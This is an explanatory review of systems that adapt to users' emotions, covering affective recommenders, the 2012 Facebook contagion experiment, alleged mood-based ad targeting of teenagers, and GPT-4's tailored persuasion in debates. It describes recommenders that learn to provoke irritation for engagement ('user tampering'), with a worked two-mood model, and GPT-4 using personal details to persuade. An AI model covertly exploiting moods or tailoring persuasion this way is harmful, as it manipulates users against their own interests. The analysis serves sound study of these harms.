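# Systems that adapt to users' emotions to hold their attention: the evidence on persuasion, arousal and agitation

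## How a system can read a mood and act on it

Most social media feeds, games, advertisements and chatbots use software that learns from a person's past behaviour to choose what to show them next. Companies usually tune this software for engagement, meaning measured use of the product, such as clicks, replies, viewing time, rounds played or days returned. How people use a product depends partly on how they feel. A bored person might scroll past a post that an angry person would stop to answer. Software that adapts to behaviour can therefore end up adapting to mood without anyone planning it, though the designers of some products did plan it.

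In the late 1990s the computer scientist Rosalind Picard proposed that machines should recognise and respond to feelings such as frustration and interest, and the field of affective computing grew from that proposal. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers from the field on recommender systems (programs that pick songs, videos, posts or products for a user) that take feelings into account. Much of that work has friendly aims, such as choosing relaxing music after a stressful day. The worry is that the same methods could be used to get more clicks, and if a user clicks more when upset, upsetting them would serve that goal.

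### The loop

*Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023) divides the process into four phases. A game provokes a feeling, senses its outward signs, infers the feeling from those signs, and adjusts what comes next. Feeds and chatbots can run much the same cycle, usually with a learning step at the end.

A system can read mood from the face, the voice, the heart, the skin, or how people use the product. Few consumer products measure heart rate or sweat while people play or scroll. Yannakakis and Melhart note that most such sensors are intrusive, noisy and rare outside laboratories. But every product has its own logs of taps, pauses, scrolling speed, typed words and replies. These logs are very easy to collect, but they are ambiguous. A player who stops pressing buttons may be planning a move, talking on the phone, or bored.

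The system next estimates the person's state. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* explains that common programs for reading faces look for small muscle movements from a standard catalogue of 46 and match the combinations to emotions. Raised inner brows, lowered brows and downturned lip corners together count as sadness, and stronger movements count as greater sadness.

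In the usual design that Hasan and Bunescu describe, an ordinary recommender lists candidate items, and a second stage reorders them by how well each suits the user's estimated feeling. To make that match, software also scores the emotional tone of the items, using lyrics, reviews, or the colours or faces on a poster.

Finally, the system records what the person does and updates its predictions. X, for example, learns which posts to show next from the replies a post draws. The goal that designers set for this step determines how the mood estimate is used. StartleMart, a game that Yannakakis and Melhart use as an example, is meant as therapy for patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. It takes them through a virtual supermarket, measures their stress from the skin, and triggers war sounds and flashbacks according to that measurement. A designer could change the goal to time played without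 changing the sensing.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often place feelings on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Joy is pleasant and activated, sadness is unpleasant and low in energy, and contentment is pleasant and calm. Anger and anxiety are unpleasant and highly activated, a combination called agitation. Psychologists also distinguish emotions, which are brief and have a definite trigger, from moods, which last longer and often lack one. Engineers tend to blur the two, as Hasan and Bunescu complain, and in practice "mood adaptation" covers both.

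Arousal matters to engagement because most engagement measures count actions, and arousing or tense events raise activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body to act. Furious and delighted people both reply, share and tap, while contented or gloomy people may do little of this. Because a reply count doesn't record tone, a system that maximises replies can come to favour arousing material, whether it angers or delights people.

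That argument rests on how products measure use, and it has obvious gaps. People can watch for a long time in a dull, low-energy state, and strong enough fear or disgust may make someone close the app. Simulations cannot settle the question either. Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, built a simulated video platform on which emotional intensity feeds directly into a video's engagement score, so the link between feeling and engagement is an assumption of the simulation. Finding out whether real feeds favour anger requires audits and experiments on real users.

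### How well software reads faces and text

Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, reviewed 167 studies of face-reading software. They distinguish recognising the expression a face displays, which nearly all of this work does, from determining what the person feels, which is harder. Product descriptions often omit this distinction.

Programs are only moderately accurate even at the easier task of labelling facial expressions. On AffectNet, a large collection of face photographs from the web, the best programs match the official label about 68% of the time when choosing among seven or eight expressions. When two people labelled the same photographs, they agreed on 60.7%, so the programs may be near the highest score that such inconsistent labels allow. Accuracy also drops when a program is tested on a different collection from the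 one it was trained on. One program labelled 92% of the faces in another collection correctly after training on that collection, but 76% after training on AffectNet. When tested on AffectNet, it scored 66% after training on AffectNet and 48% after training on the other collection.

A test closer to felt emotion uses videos of people who rated their own reactions. The best correlation between the software's readings and those ratings is 0.53, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Automated face analysis is also less accurate for negative expressions than for positive ones, according to *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*. This is a problem for anyone who wants to detect agitation, whether to exploit it or relieve it.

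*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and language models identify a writer's emotions from text. In the study, 123 American social media users marked which of 27 emotions, or none, each of their own posts expressed, for a total of 729 posts. Six strangers and five language models then tried to guess the writers' answers. Their guesses were scored using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when guesses include more of the writer's emotions and fewer wrong ones. The language models averaged 0.40. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and strangers who differed on at least two of those scored 0.28.

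The models in that test date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Choosing among 27 emotions is also much harder than telling irritated from calm, and a platform has months of a user's history, while the strangers had one post. Still, the evidence supports only a weak reading of one person at one moment. That can be enough for a company whose feed has millions of users, because it can profit from guesses that are right slightly more often than chance. Georgiou and colleagues note that marketers mostly use face analysis to chart the reactions of whole audiences.

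### Adapting with and without a measure of emotion

In explicit mood adaptation, the system estimates the user's emotion, or the user states it, and the system uses that estimate to choose what to show. Jain and colleagues offer a clear case, and one with kind intentions. Their program gives each user a label from the day's behaviour: much scrolling with little watching means "stressed", a burst of likes and shares means "excited", passive use means "disappointed". When a bad state persists for about three days, control passes from an ordinary engagement ranker to a second program that also earns reward for the user's recovery. They report better recovery with little loss of engagement. But the 1,000 users were simulated and the labels were rules of thumb, so nobody has checked whether heavy scrollers are in fact stressed. (European Union law draws its line elsewhere, and counts only inference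 from biometric data as emotion recognition.)

In implicit mood adaptation, the system learns from behaviour that happens to vary with emotion, so its choices follow mood even though it never measures emotion. Hasan and Bunescu describe a music recommender that is a borderline case, because its designers were trying to capture emotion but the program does not label any feelings. It records keystrokes, mouse clicks, and how long the user holds down each key and the mouse button. It stores these measurements with every song the user picks, and later suggests songs picked when the measurements were similar.

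Engagement-based ranking orders content by the predicted chance that a user will react to it or stay with it. Such a system could favour emotional content even if its designers never thought about emotion. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider it plausible that recommenders have learned to recognise anger-inducing posts and rank them higher because they bring engagement. They grant that social networks and supply and demand probably explain part of the spread of such posts. They also point out that platforms have had to manually demote angry content and clickbait.

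This becomes more serious when a system plans ahead. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, can maximise the total reward over many steps instead of the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) applies it to recommendation, training the program to maximise cumulative engagement over a session that runs until the user leaves. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses a causal diagram to show that such a system can increase later engagement by shifting a user's opinions, which the paper calls "user tampering".

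### An invented example with two moods

In this example, a user is either calm or irritated, and at each step a feed shows one neutral or provocative item. The item affects how likely the user is to engage now and how likely they are to be irritated at the next step. The numbers that follow are invented.

| User's mood | Item shown | Chance of engaging now | Chance of being irritated next |
|---|---|---|---|
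| Calm | Neutral | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Calm | Provocative | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Irritated | Neutral | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Irritated | Provocative | 0.20 | 0.9 |

A calm user slightly prefers neutral items. An irritated user strongly prefers provocative ones, and those keep the irritation going.

In the long run, the user is irritated for a share *a* / (1 + *a* − *b*) of the time, where *a* is the chance that a calm user becomes irritated and *b* is the chance that an irritated user stays irritated. With neutral items only, that share is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. Average engagement is the engagement in each mood weighted by the share of time spent in it: 0.83 × 0.10 + 0.17 × 0.06, or about 0.093. The same method gives the results for the other rules.

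| Rule | Time irritated | Engagement per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 17% | 0.093 |
| Best item for the present mood | 50% | 0.15 |
| Always provocative | 83% | 0.18 |

Under the middle rule, the system never provokes a calm user, because that would immediately reduce engagement. It feeds irritation only after the irritation has arisen on its own, yet the user still ends up irritated half the time.

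A system that plans ahead accepts a small loss in engagement now for a larger gain later. Suppose it looks two steps ahead with a calm user. Showing a neutral item now and the best item next brings an expected 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21. Starting with a provocative item brings 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23, because the user is then more likely to be irritated, and irritated users engage more. The system makes this choice using a table of what tends to follow what, without any concept of anger.

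The system may not even need the table. Engineers who measure no moods could test an all-provocative feed against an all-neutral one. At the first step after the switch, engagement would rise from 0.093 to 0.10, a difference they might dismiss. If they left the test running, it would climb to 0.18, and nearly all of the gain would come from users whose mood the feed had changed. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that repeated retraining and tuning for profit may push a system towards long-run strategies that nobody programmed into it.

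Provoking calm users would remain worthwhile in the long run until the 0.20 in the table fell to 0.11. A larger limitation is that users in the example cannot quit. If irritated users were likely to delete the app, a system that plans ahead might do better by keeping them calm, so the same method may soothe or provoke depending on what real users do.

### Persuasion, manipulation and welcome help

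Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, where ordinary persuasion informs it. The edges are disputed. Carroll and colleagues sort the competing definitions by four ingredients:

- incentive: the system gains from changing the person
- intent: it acts on that gain systematically, and not by accident
- covertness: the person does not know how the influence works
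- harm: the person ends up worse off

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. On one account, people who know about the influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not, whereas manipulation requires that they be at least partly unaware of it.

Intent is harder to establish. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, follows an account on which carelessness is enough for manipulation, so someone can manipulate a person without intending to or checking whether they are. This account fits the invented feed fairly well, because its engineers wanted clicks and its users had no way to see why they were getting angrier in the evenings.

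Some systems that respond to feeling are acceptable. A listener who asks for calming music knows what it is for and will probably be glad of it afterwards. Farina accepts that software which nudges a patient away from a dangerous surge of emotion can be welcome. Influence can also stir strong feeling without being manipulative. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic warnings about smoking as an example that people hesitate to call manipulation.

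People's moods and opinions change even without a recommender, so judging whether one has caused harm requires a comparison, but even a neutral feed is a design choice. One option Carroll and colleagues discuss is to ask users, for example, how much time they would like to spend on the product next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. Their answers can differ sharply from what they click on. The answers are imperfect evidence, and companies have reasons to ignore them, but they at least base the judgement on what users say they want.

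### What a full demonstration needs

To show that a product exploits mood, an investigator would have to establish four links:

1. The system detects the person's state, or something that varies with it.
2. It selects content by that state.
3. The person's state changes as a result.
4. The person's behaviour then changes in a way the person would not endorse.

Each step from detecting a mood to influencing behaviour requires different evidence. Testing detection requires comparing the system's estimates with what people report feeling. Showing that the system selects content by mood requires internal logs, or an audit that compares what the same people receive in different moods. Showing that the content changes mood requires an experiment that assigns content at random and measures mood afterwards. Testing the effect on behaviour requires a record of what people did and some account of what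 they wanted. Companies have the behavioural records but rarely ask people what they wanted.

A product can be harmful even when one link in the chain is missing. In the invented example, the all-provocative feed shows every user the same thing in every mood, so the selection link is missing, yet this rule leaves people irritated 83% of the time.

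## The Facebook news feed experiment of 2012

For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the news feeds of several hundred thousand users and then counted the emotional words those users wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results more than two years later in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Kramer was a data scientist at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University when the study ran. The experiment tested whether what a feed shows changes how its readers feel, which is one step between detecting a mood and exploiting it.

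The experiment tested for emotional contagion, in which one person's emotion leads others to feel the same, often without noticing. *A scoping review of emotional contagion research with human subjects* (Michalec, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic process in which people copy each other's expressions, voices and movements and come to feel the same way. Written posts have none of those cues, so it was unclear whether contagion could happen in a feed. A rival theory predicted that friends' happy posts would make readers feel worse by comparison. Kramer said he wanted to test that worry, but he also gave a commercial reason, quoted in Fortune's *Facebook legally toys with users' emotions in the name of science* (2014). He was concerned that friends' negativity "might lead people to avoid visiting Facebook".

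### How Facebook changed the feed

The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. A word-counting program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Facebook ran two trials at the same time, one that removed some positive posts from users' feeds and one that removed some negative posts. Each time a user opened the feed, the software dropped each post of the chosen kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID number. Dropped posts stayed on friends' pages and could appear in the feed on another visit.

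The two trials needed separate control groups because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. Dropping a tenth of the positive posts removes 4.68% of the feed, so control users in that trial lost 4.68% of the posts in their feeds at random. Control users in the negative-post trial lost 2.24%. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one update that week, and the experiment measured the percentage of positive and negative words in those updates.

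The experiment did not adapt to users' moods. Facebook assigned people by ID number, so a cheerful user and a miserable one had the same chance of losing happy posts, and LIWC scored users' own updates only to measure the outcome. (Whether Facebook could detect individual moods became an issue with its 2017 document on teenagers.) The software did not pick posts to increase engagement either, although the authors describe the study as one of Facebook's regular tests of what users find engaging. It sorted posts only by whether they were positive or negative, so furious and gloomy posts were grouped together and the results cannot separate agitation from sadness.

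### The results

All four changes were in the direction expected from contagion. The table shows the differences from the control groups, in percentage points of all words written and in standard deviations (SD, the usual spread between people).

| Posts thinned out | Positive words users wrote | Negative words users wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 points (0.02 SD) | +0.04 points (printed as 0.001 SD) |
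| Negative | +0.06 points (0.008 SD) | −0.07 points (0.02 SD) |

Pew Research Center's *Facebook's experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014) restates the first row as about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words written and four more negative words per 10,000.

The effect size of 0.001 SD is probably a misprint. A change of 0.04 percentage points equals 0.001 SD only if the SD is 40 points, and a share that averages under 2% cannot have an SD above about 14 points. The test statistic printed beside it implies roughly 0.01 SD, and the same calculation reproduces the other three values in the table. The result for positive words when negative posts were reduced also contains an error. The paper gives a P value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the posts had no effect) below 0.003, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.03, which makes this the weakest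 of the four results.

### What a thousandth of a standard deviation amounts to

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that even the smaller effect, 0.001 SD, was "not negligible", because at Facebook's scale in early 2013 it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

The effect on any one person was tiny. In a blog post defending the study, *In defense of Facebook*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni likened 0.02 SD to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average. On that scale, 0.001 SD is about the thickness of a hair. Participants wrote around 200 words each that week, so the drop of 0.1 percentage points amounts to one positive word fewer every five weeks, and the rise of 0.04 points to one extra negative word about every three months.

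The arithmetic behind the platform-wide total is sound. Facebook had some 800 million users around that time (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*). If they had all written as much as the participants, a rise of 0.04 points would have added about 9 million negative words a day. Many users write nothing, and an effect of 0.001 SD would be about a tenth as large, but "hundreds of thousands" is still plausible. On the same assumption, however, users would have been writing around 360 million negative words a day anyway, and the change for each user would still have been tiny.

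A tiny effect across many users matters more if some of them are close to serious distress. Suppose mood follows a bell curve and anyone more than two standard deviations (SDs) below the average is in serious distress. Lowering everyone's mood by 0.001 SD would then push about 54 more people per million below that line, or 43,000 among 800 million users. A drop of 0.02 SD would add about 1,100 per million. These would be serious numbers even though hardly anyone would notice a change in their own mood.

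But the sum holds only if word use tracks mood and the shift lasts, and the experiment established neither. The effect must also be the same everywhere, which the statistician Andrew Gelman doubts. An effect of +0.02 in one place and time "could well be -0.02 somewhere else", he writes in *If you do an experiment with 700,000 participants* (2014).

### Did anyone feel different?

Counting words is a crude way to measure feeling. Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, relays an example from the psychologist John Grohol in which LIWC gives "I am not happy" a positive score for "happy" and a negative one for "not".

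Later studies compared such counts with people's own reports of their feelings. Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, repeatedly asked 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users about their feelings over a week. Participants' ratings of the emotions in their own posts had a low to moderate correlation with how they had felt, but LIWC's ratings showed no association. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, similarly found in four studies of young adults that emotion words on Facebook did not predict reported feelings, but human judges' ratings of the posts did.

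Kramer and his co-authors had defended LIWC by citing earlier studies that used it. Panger checked those studies and found little support for the program. In one, whose lead author was Guillory, LIWC could not distinguish groups passing on negative emotion from groups passing on neutral emotion.

Random errors in the word counts, however, are unlikely to have produced gaps as clear as the two largest ones, because they average out over 155,000 people per group. They also make a real effect look smaller in SD units. Panger cites a study in which word counts correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with people's general tendency to feel good or bad. If that held for passing moods too, and if people changed their words only because their feelings had changed, a shift of 0.02 SD in words would imply a shift of 0.1 to 0.2 SD in feeling. If they changed their words for some other reason, the shift in feeling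 could be zero.

Yarkoni thinks much of the effect has causes other than a change in mood. Someone who opens Facebook to boast about a day at the beach and sees that an acquaintance's father has died may hold the post back out of tact without feeling any sadder. The paper argues that imitation alone could not explain why users wrote more positive words when the feed had fewer negative posts.

That answer fails because, as Panger points out, removing posts of one kind raises the share of the other kind among those that remain. If 46.8% of posts are positive, 22.4% negative and the rest neutral, dropping half of the positive ones raises the negative share to about 29%, while in the control group it stays at 22.4%. A user who matched the tone of the feed would then write fewer positive words and more negative ones, as observed. This calculation ignores posts with both kinds of word, and Kramer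 told Panger that he did not know how many there were.

The experiment does not rule out the comparison theory either. People who envy their friends' holidays may not want to say so on Facebook, and may even respond with cheerful posts. Asking users directly how they felt would have helped. Later experiments on X did this by putting questions about anger in the feed.

### People also wrote less

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and users who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. For someone who writes 200 words a week, a 3.3% drop is six or seven words, far more than the fifth of a word by which positive language changed. A company that measures engagement would probably have found the drop in total words more useful than the change in positive language.

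This drop complicates the mood results, since someone who writes less uses fewer emotional words of every kind. The researchers therefore compared percentages of emotional words instead of counts. This corrects for the overall drop but not for a change in which updates people choose to write, as with Yarkoni's beachgoer.

Removing positive posts reduced the number of words people wrote in status updates more than removing negative posts did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if negative posts were what kept people active. The trial that removed positive posts did remove about twice as many emotional posts, but the drop in words was eleven times as large. Status updates are only one kind of engagement, though, and the paper does not report replies or time spent.

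### Later studies

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest parallel, which Kramer co-wrote, came out three months before the Facebook paper. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rainfall in place of an experimental manipulation. Rain in a city cut the number of positive posts there by 1.19% and raised the number of negative ones by 1.16%. Each extra negative post in the rainy city went with 1.29 more negative posts among friends in dry cities, and each extra positive post with 1.75 more positive ones. As a check, the researchers tested whether future rain predicted today's posts, and it did not. This is good evidence that emotional *expression* spreads, but the study used LIWC, as the 2012 experiment did, so it cannot show that feelings spread.

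Takahashi and Tsugawa (2026), in *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent*, used emotion labels that users chose for their own posts instead of word counts. They compared about a million posts with those made in the previous three hours by the people each user followed. For all seven emotions studied, the same emotion was more common than usual in those earlier posts, by as much as 61% for hopeful or determined posts. They did not control what anyone saw, and they acknowledge that friends may resemble each other or be reacting to the same events.

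Panger, who questioned people over a week, found by contrast that the emotions over-represented in posts did not tend to show up in how people felt while browsing. Browsing mostly went with low arousal, as people wound down, and with feelings that leaned slightly towards unpleasant. These averages predate today's feeds and could hide a minority who were getting angry, but they don't fit the idea that social media keeps most users agitated.

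### Consent and ethics review

The public outcry in 2014 was mostly about ethics. According to the section *Emotional Contagion* in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the two main complaints were that participants had agreed only to Facebook's ordinary terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study.

The authors had argued that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy amounted to informed consent. But the policy in force in January 2012 did not mention research, according to *In re: Facebook*, a case page from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. Facebook added the word "research" that May. The company replied, Vincent reports, that whatever the policy's wording, it had always asked permission to use people's information to improve its services.

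Cornell's institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people, decided that it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had already run the experiment and Hancock had worked only with the results. Yet the paper's list of contributions names all three authors as designers of the research. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, first told *The Atlantic* that a local board had approved the study. She later explained that the authors had reported Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset".

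In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (July 2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish the study. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on human research that the journal normally applies. But he called it "a matter of concern" that the company might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. EPIC filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, and regulators in Ireland and Britain said they would look into the matter.

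*Beyond the EULA* (2017) points out that Facebook had no way to exclude vulnerable people from the experiment and did not measure harm to individuals. Better terms of service would not have solved either problem. The tiny average effect is therefore limited reassurance, since a few users could have reacted badly without noticeably changing the average.

The study also had defenders. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and 32 other ethicists wrote in *Nature* that the experiment was not an egregious breach of ethics or law, and objected to penalising Facebook for publishing when companies study users for profit anyway. Gelman similarly compared the study to A/B tests, in which companies routinely show different users different versions of a product. Yarkoni predicted that companies would respond to the backlash by continuing such experiments but no longer publishing them, and *Bit by Bit* reports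 that some observers think this has happened. Facebook set up an internal ethics review, though *Beyond the EULA* finds that it includes little about reducing the impact on participants.

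## Advertising and persuasion aimed at a person's state of mind

Facebook's 2012 experiment did not take into account how users already felt. A document leaked from the company in 2017 suggested that its staff could track young users' moods and had considered what this might be worth to advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, denies offering any way to target ads by mood. The closest evidence on whether such ads would sell more comes from experiments that tailored messages to people's personality, politics or age.

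### The leaked document

On 1 May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported that it had obtained 23 pages marked "Confidential: Internal Only" from Facebook's Sydney office. Dixit reported in the BuzzFeed News article *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* that Facebook staff had written that the company's algorithms could detect from young people's posts and contacts when they felt "worthless", "insecure", "stressed" or a "failure". Some of these users were only 14. The staff also described how advertisers could reach them at moments when they "need a confidence boost".

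The figures in RNZ's *What's on your mind?* (2017) add up to 6.4 million people in Australia and New Zealand: 1.9 million school pupils with an average age of 16, 1.5 million students averaging 21, and 3 million young workers averaging 26. Most of the people in the data were probably adults, although the coverage was mostly about insecure teenagers.

In a short statement, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the story misleading and said it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves on Facebook, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. Facebook admitted that the research had skipped the company's normal review process. RNZ reported that Facebook also acknowledged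 that an advertiser had received the document.

Even if Facebook was right about the tools and the data, the analysis could still have helped an advertiser time ads by mood. Dixit quotes its finding that "Monday - Thursday is about building confidence; the weekend is for broadcasting achievements". An advertiser who had read this could buy ads for 16-year-olds from Monday to Thursday using only age and date, with no special tool or data about any individual. This would be a very blunt form of mood targeting, since many teenagers feel fine on those days.

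### Wynn-Williams's allegations

Sarah Wynn-Williams joined Facebook in 2011, ran its international public policy work, and later wrote *Careless People*, a memoir about the company. In April 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook had targeted 13- to 17-year-olds when they felt bad. She said the company could identify when they were "feeling worthless or helpless or like a failure" and shared this with advertisers (Dataconomy, 2025). The reason she gave was that advertisers know people are more likely to buy something when they don't feel good about themselves.

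Her most striking example, about girls who delete selfies, has several versions. According to After Babel's *What Careless People Teaches Us About the Tech Lobby's Playbook*, the book says Facebook worked with a beauty company to track when a teenage girl deleted a selfie, and showed her a beauty ad at that moment. In Dataconomy's account of the hearing, a deleted selfie might trigger such ads. A week after the hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, put the allegation to Meta in a letter. In that letter (Grassley, 2025), advertisers target the girl, and they sell weight-loss supplements as well as beauty products. The accounts leave unclear whether the allegation concerns one company's campaign or a general practice, and who chose when to show the ads.

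If any version is accurate, the practice fits most definitions of manipulation, because the girl could not know why the ad appeared at that moment and the advertiser would be relying on her low opinion of herself.

Senators also sent Wynn-Williams written questions. Her replies, Wynn-Williams (2025), *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, do not repeat the selfie story, though they list deleted posts among the data that Meta analyses. She wrote that emotional targeting was "widespread throughout my years at Meta", and that Meta systematically identified teenagers in a fragile state and sold advertisers access to them. But she defined the practice broadly, as using any of Meta's data to help advertisers appeal to people's "emotional vulnerabilities or desires", which a lot of ordinary advertising does.

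The two documents she cited do not establish the narrower claim. One is marketing research from 2016 that gives generic advice on how brands can "tap into emotions". The other is a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from what people do on a social network. Emotional stability is a lasting trait, so knowing it would not tell an advertiser how someone felt at a particular moment. The application also does not show that the method was used, because companies patent many things they never use.

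Her policy job also limited what she could have seen. By After Babel's account, she first learned of emotional targeting in April 2017, when Facebook put her on the team that handled the leak. She writes that the team then discovered the practice was widespread. She would have had a good view of how executives discussed the matter, but perhaps not of how the advertising software worked.

Meta disputes all this, saying that the book contains fabrications and that nobody checked it properly. The publisher stands by the book. Grassley says Meta has consistently answered questions about the targeting allegations by pointing to its 2017 statement.

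### Messages between Facebook staff

That statement looks weaker now that Grassley has published Facebook employees' messages about it. As the company worked out its response to *The Australian*, Joel Kaplan, then its vice president for global public policy, asked whether it was really unable to confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or "how someone is feeling". Rob Sherman, then the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." In a separate exchange, an employee mentioned a research topic on young mothers' emotional state and worried about a "slippery slope" because some behavioural targeting did take place.

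Sherman may have known of cases in which Facebook targeted people based on their emotions. He may also have meant that he could not rule it out, which would be understandable if the advertising software learned automatically whom to show each ad. If girls who have just deleted a photo click on make-up ads slightly more often than usual, the software could start showing them those ads after a deletion. This would be implicit mood adaptation, and Facebook could truthfully say that it offered advertisers no tool for it. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would reconcile the public denial with the private admission.

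In September 2025 three senators described another document in a letter, which Senator Grassley's office released as *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025). The document is a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24, which looked at the "emotional triggers" that lead young people to share material from brands. One slide lists agencies, brands and sales staff among the intended audience. To the senators, this appears to contradict Facebook's claim that it offered no targeting tools. The study is weak evidence of that, because a survey of 1,000 people is market research and cannot identify which teenagers feel low at a given moment. It does show that Facebook had studied young people's emotions for commercial reasons three years before the leak, so the Sydney document was not an isolated case.

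The senators wrote that Meta has not questioned the accuracy of the messages but has not answered most of their questions. In July 2025 it sent research on Instagram and teenage girls that was already public, and pointed to its rules on new targeting categories, which it had updated after the 2017 story. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained in March that they still had no full response. Grassley was asking again in July, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

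The public record therefore includes an analysis of young people's moods that reached at least one advertiser and an internal admission that Facebook could not deny targeting by feeling, but no actual campaign. The senators have not described any advertiser's order to target insecure teenagers, any log of ads delivered after a low moment, or any sales figures. None of the accounts of the deleted selfies names the beauty company. It remains unknown whether Facebook delivered ads in this way and, if so, whether they increased sales.

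### Ads matched to personality

There is more research on ads that match a person's lasting traits. The best-known test is a field experiment that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. They predicted the personalities of Facebook users and showed more than 3.5 million people ads written to suit one of two traits, extraversion (how outgoing someone is) or openness to experience (how drawn they are to new ideas). *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that matched ads were more persuasive, judging by what people bought, but stresses that Matz and colleagues did not claim every individual could be targeted successfully.

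The scale is impressive, and purchases are a better measure than opinions about an ad. But in experiments on an advertising platform, the software can choose which members of an audience see each ad. Two ads may therefore reach different sorts of people, which may explain some of the difference in sales.

Language models made matching messages to people much cheaper, because a company no longer needs a copywriter for each type of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were significantly more influential than untailored ones.

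*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested political ads in four experiments, one with 440 British participants and three with about 800 each. Participants rated how persuasive they found each of ten ads in Facebook's format. These ratings are an imperfect substitute for actual persuasion. In a meta-analysis cited in the paper, they correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, so they account for about 17% of the variation in those outcomes.

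In a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, the same kind of ad kept its advantage even when participants knew about the targeting. If that holds outside the laboratory, labels on personalised ads will be less effective than the limits on such advertising that the European Union is considering. However, this study compared ads that matched a person's openness with ads that clashed with it. The advantage could come from a good match persuading people or from a bad match putting them off, and the difference matters to an advertiser deciding whether to pay for personal data.

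In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) discuss their earlier experiment, in which a language model tailored political messages to people's demographic details. The tailoring made no difference, but they had tested only one model with one set of instructions, and they expected later experiments to find an advantage.

### GPT-4 in debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, studied persuasion in conversation rather than single messages. They had 900 people debate online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The topics were American social and political questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against, regardless of what they believed.

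In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured the odds that they would end up closer to the opponent's side. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who received none of these facts.

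| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues interpret it to mean that, excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time (1.812 divided by 2.812). In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

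Part of that difference arose because participants in the other three conditions tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, and away from their opponent's. This did not happen with GPT-4 when it had personal details. Its persuasive effect was not statistically significant, however, on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

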